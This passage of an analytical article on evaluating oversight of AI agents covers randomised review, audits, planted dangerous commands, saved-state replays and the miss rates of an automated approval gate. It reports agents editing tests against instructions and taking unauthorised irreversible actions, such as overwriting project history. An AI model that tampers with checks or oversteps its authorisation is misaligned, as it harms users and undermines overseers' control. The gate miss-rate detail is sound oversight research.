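2. Subtract from the episode's final outcome the assumed effects of all later reviews.
3. If the present call was reviewed, subtract the assumed effect of that review too.
4. Choose the weights that make the remainder unrelated to the coin flip for the present call, among episodes with similar histories. With the right weights, the remainder estimates the outcome without any of these reviews, which a coin flip cannot predict.

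To evaluate a whole policy, the analyst corrects each episode's outcome by adding the effects of missing reviews that the policy would have required and subtracting the effects of actual reviews that it would have skipped. Suppose reviewing a cancellation raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points and any other review raises it by 2. In one episode, a cancellation ran without review and two other calls were reviewed. For a policy of reviewing only cancellations, the analyst adds 10 points to that episode's outcome and subtracts 4, which is 2 for each unneeded review. The average corrected outcome over all episodes estimates the policy's success rate.

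The retail experiment ran each of two agents for 2,280 episodes. For the weaker agent, GPT-5 nano, the estimated effect of review was positive both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. The evidence was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but the interval for payment changes included zero. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read data made almost no difference on average, though reviewing requests for account details helped.

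The researchers checked the model by running nine review policies directly with GPT-5 nano, using 456 episodes per policy. Both methods estimated that all nine policies improved success, and their 95% intervals overlapped every time. The direct estimate fell inside the model's interval for eight of the nine. This is encouraging, but estimates with overlapping intervals can still differ considerably, and the check covered one small agent in one environment. The model can reuse the original 2,280 randomised episodes to estimate the effect of a tenth policy, whereas the nine direct tests took 4,104 episodes and a tenth would need more.

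The same data can also suggest where to concentrate review. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing calls to one tool that constructs timestamps raised the task score by an estimated 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). For the wider group of time and calculation tools, the estimated gain was only 1.8 points, and the interval included zero. But the researchers examined 49 groups of calls without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Even if review had no effect anywhere, two or three of the 49 intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. The researchers recommend testing promising groups in a new experiment.

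Experimenters can randomise exposure to a threat instead of randomising review. Sawarni and colleagues gave a coding agent either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which its instructions prohibited. The message increased rule violations by an estimated 9.4 percentage points after the agent's fifth failed attempt and by 3.3 points after its first. The intervals overlap, so the difference is uncertain, but such results could help developers decide when an agent most needs supervision.

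In a live system, randomisation is safest where it adds review. A developer could randomly select half of the actions that now run under standing permissions and send them to a gate. This would show the effect of extending review without letting more actions run unreviewed.

### Random audits

An audit selects cases after the decision, with a probability that the software records. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a content-review system at Pinterest that works this way. A model scores images and their text for low quality when simpler models can't settle the case. Items that score above a threshold go to human reviewers, and the rest pass automatically. Reviewers label nearly all the items they receive, but see passed items mainly when an audit selects them.

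The labels are therefore missing for items that passed, whereas a log of agent actions lacks outcomes for those that did not. To estimate the share of low-quality items that the model misses, the researchers use inverse-probability weights. With q as the probability that an item receives a label, the miss rate is

(sum of 1/q over low-quality items found among those that passed) / (sum of 1/q over all low-quality items found).

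Suppose the model passes 4,000 items and sends 6,000 to people, who find that 900 are low-quality. An audit of a random 2% of the passed items examines 80 and finds two low-quality ones. Each represents 50 passed items, so about 100 low-quality items passed, and the miss rate is 100/1,000, or 10%. Without the weights, the miss rate would appear to be 2/902, or 0.2%. The weighted estimate is still imprecise because it depends on only two items, and its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 28%.

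Pinterest's new model passed 42% of the difficult items automatically, up from 20% with the previous system, while the estimated miss rate fell slightly. Weighted audits let the company compare those miss rates. Gao and colleagues also clip extreme weights, which tends to lower the estimated miss rate, because the audited items that passed are the ones with large weights.

They also found that selective labels can damage a model that learns from them. In one test, they retrained the model on its known mistakes, based on the available labels. When the lowest-scoring half of items passed, the retrained model missed 72% of the low-quality items, compared with 16% for a model retrained on a random sample. A gate retrained only on its known mistakes could have the same problem.

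Such audits can find unnoticed harm from an agent's approved actions, because those actions have already run. They can also check whether people would have agreed with a block, but the only way to learn what a blocked command would have done is to run it.

### Random releases

To estimate how harmful blocked actions are, an organisation could execute a random sample of them. It should draw the sample after the reviewer decides, and the reviewer should not know which blocks the organisation will override. The sample is then representative of the blocked actions, including in any features the reviewer knew about. It can also cover kinds of action that no reviewer ever approves.

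Estimating a 20% harm rate to within 5 percentage points takes about

1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.05² ≈ 246

executions. In the worked example, that is about a fifth of the 1,200 blocked risky proposals. In the variant where reviewers had private knowledge, 37% of the blocked risky proposals would have done harm, and a sample of this size would give an interval from about 31% to 43%. It would show that the 20% rate among approved actions does not apply to blocked ones.

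Outside a sandbox, those 246 executions would cause about 49 harms if the harm rate were 20% and about 90 if it were 37%. The problem is worse for severe harm. Even 3,000 releases with no leaks would still be consistent with a leak rate of up to about 1 in 1,000, and any of them could have leaked the company's source code. An organisation might accept random releases of actions whose worst consequence is small and easy to reverse, but it can reasonably release dangerous ones only in a sandbox.

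The sandbox adds the assumption that an action does the same harm there as in the real system. This is plausible for a command that deletes files, if the copy contains the same files. A copy can show which branches an agent's clean-up command would remove, but not whether a colleague still needed them. For a command that sends data to an outside server, the organisation can substitute false data and a server it controls. That would show whether the command transmits the data, but someone would still have to estimate what the recipient would have done with the real data.

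*Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares ways of approving coding agents' commands, and its test software rolls back a command if the approver blocks it. A similar system could record the command's effect on the files before undoing it, which would give blocked commands at least a partial outcome. Rolling back the files would not retrieve data that had already left the machine.

### Planted commands

A planted command lets an experimenter test reviewers without executing anything dangerous. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a special environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

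Of 1,053 commands, people blocked 143 and auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, so the number both blocked and the number neither blocked can be found by subtraction.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode approved | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

According to the table, if these people had reviewed only the commands that auto mode approved, and had behaved the same way, they would have stopped six of the 116. In practice, they might pay more attention if they received fewer prompts, or less if they trusted auto mode.

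The 13.6% detection rate may be too low for developers working on their own projects, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but Anthropic does not say that it randomised when the planted commands appeared, and people who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50.

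### From a detection rate to harm averted

A detection rate is the share of dangerous proposals that a reviewer blocks. To calculate harm averted, an analyst also needs to know how often agents make such proposals and how much harm each would cause.

Suppose every proposal like the planted ones would do harm if executed. Replacing these testers with auto mode would then prevent fewer than one additional harm per 10,000 proposals if such proposals make up one in 10,000, and about 75 if they make up one in 100. The results of Anthropic's study are equally consistent with both rates.

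The frequency of dangerous proposals also affects whether a gate is worth using. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 40 per 10,000. That many unnecessary blocks could be acceptable if the gate also prevents 75 harms, but possibly not if it prevents only one minor harm. An organisation could estimate the frequency by auditing a random sample of proposals, but it would need a very large sample if dangerous proposals are very rare.

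Auto mode's miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it approves, differs greatly between Anthropic's tests, so no single detection rate fits this calculation.

| Test set | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the gate | 7% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |

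Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 17% and 5.7%, although the first figure is based on about nine misses and its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The tests require different judgements from the gate. The synthetic leaks send sensitive data or credentials to inappropriate destinations, which the gate can often recognise. When the gate missed real actions, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this with different instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

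The gate's settings also affect the miss rate. Its fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one flags, reduced unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

Even the 52 real cases are a selective sample, because Anthropic found them in sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, and if those are harder to recognise, the true miss rate could be higher than 17%. The 7% figure for Apollo's attacks may also be too low, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the gate. Anthropic warns against treating it as the miss rate on real traffic.

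An analyst who knows the mix of dangers in deployment can combine miss rates from different tests. If 90% of dangerous proposals resembled the real cases and 10% resembled the synthetic leaks, the combined miss rate would be about 16%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 7%. The calculation should also account for severity, since one leaked database may do more harm than many deleted branches.

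### Trying the other decision from a saved state

When an environment can be saved and restored, an experimenter can execute the action that did not happen and let the agent continue. AGENT-RISK did this in its reruns of refused proposals. This produces the missing outcome directly, assuming the restored environment and agent behave as the originals would have.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used it to compare five language models as live supervisors. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders and adjusted stock. The procedure for each recorded run was:

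1. The supervisor reads the run up to each irreversible action, without knowing how the run ends. It can let the action proceed or replace it with another, but it can intervene only once.
2. If it intervenes, the software restores the exact state before that action and executes the replacement. The same agent then continues alone, in five separate attempts.
3. The software also restores that state with the agent's original action and lets it continue five times. This is the placebo.
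4. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo, less 5 points for the interruption. A supervisor that doesn't intervene scores zero.

The placebo is necessary because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without help. In a related test on failed runs, restarting from a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo, researchers would credit the supervisor with such recoveries.

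Of the 87 test runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. Canale and Soulis call the average score "net damage prevented", although it measures completed tasks, and a failed task does not necessarily cause damage. The last column of the table shows the score recalculated for a setting where only 5% of runs would fail.

| Supervisor | Net score | Effect on failing runs | Interventions on succeeding runs | Net score if 5% of runs would fail |
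|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +1.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +0.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +0.7 |

The supervisors clearly prevented failures in this test, but the size of their net scores depends on 71% of the runs being failures. When the scores are recalculated for a setting where failures are rare, unnecessary interventions matter more and GPT-6 Luna loses most of its advantage. This recalculation is only approximate, because the researchers selected failures that the agent almost always repeated and successes that it usually repeated, while ordinary runs include many cases in between.

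The researchers also gave four of these models the complete failed runs, told them that the runs had failed and asked for one correction. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. The other three models showed no clear difference between the two conditions. A model that explains incidents well afterwards may be a weaker choice for live review, though the evidence for this is limited to one model.

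All of the tasks came from one simulated business, and 41 of the 62 failures came from one agent. Unnecessary interventions did little damage in this setting, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. A supervisor that replaces an action has to work out what the agent should do instead, so its score may not predict how well it would perform as a gate that can only block actions.

### Executing every option

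Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, went further and tried every permitted type of action at each decision. They copied the state of ToolSandbox at 1,036 decision points and, in separate runs from each point, made the agent ask the user a question, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. After that one turn, the agent continued freely. This produced 3,115 outcomes, including task success, the cost of the interaction and whether the agent took an irreversible action without the required authorisation.

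In 4.3% of the cases in the dataset where the agent had to ask the user first, the episode still included an unauthorised irreversible action. The rate was 3.7% when the agent had to make an irreversible change immediately, but the two rates are not directly comparable because an immediate change was an option at far fewer decision points. Asking a question is different from being blocked, but the 4.3% rate is another reason to measure the harm after a block instead of setting it to zero.

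Individual results were unreliable because the researchers ran each option only once. When they repeated the process three times at 725 decision points, the best option changed at 345 of them, or 48%. Averages over many decisions can still be informative if these variations cancel out. But to learn which option was best at one decision, an experimenter would need to run each option several times, as in ReplayRCA. Four options with five runs each would require 20 continuations per decision.

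The study also shows why the effect of one intervention may not predict the effect of many. Liu, Jiao and colleagues trained a controller on these outcomes to choose the type of action for the agent. Each outcome came from forcing one action and then letting the agent behave normally. When the controller intervened throughout an episode, it overrode 93% of decisions and lowered the average task score by 0.071, on a scale from 0 to 1. When it handed control back after choosing the same type of action three times in a row, it overrode 23% and raised the score by 0.034. Sawarni and colleagues make a similar distinction between the effect of reviewing a single call and the effect of a policy for the whole episode.

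Even with the successful version, the number of unauthorised irreversible actions rose in every evaluation for which the researchers reported it, although the controller's training had penalised such actions. Task scores alone would not have revealed this, so an experiment meant to measure harm averted has to record harm as a separate outcome.
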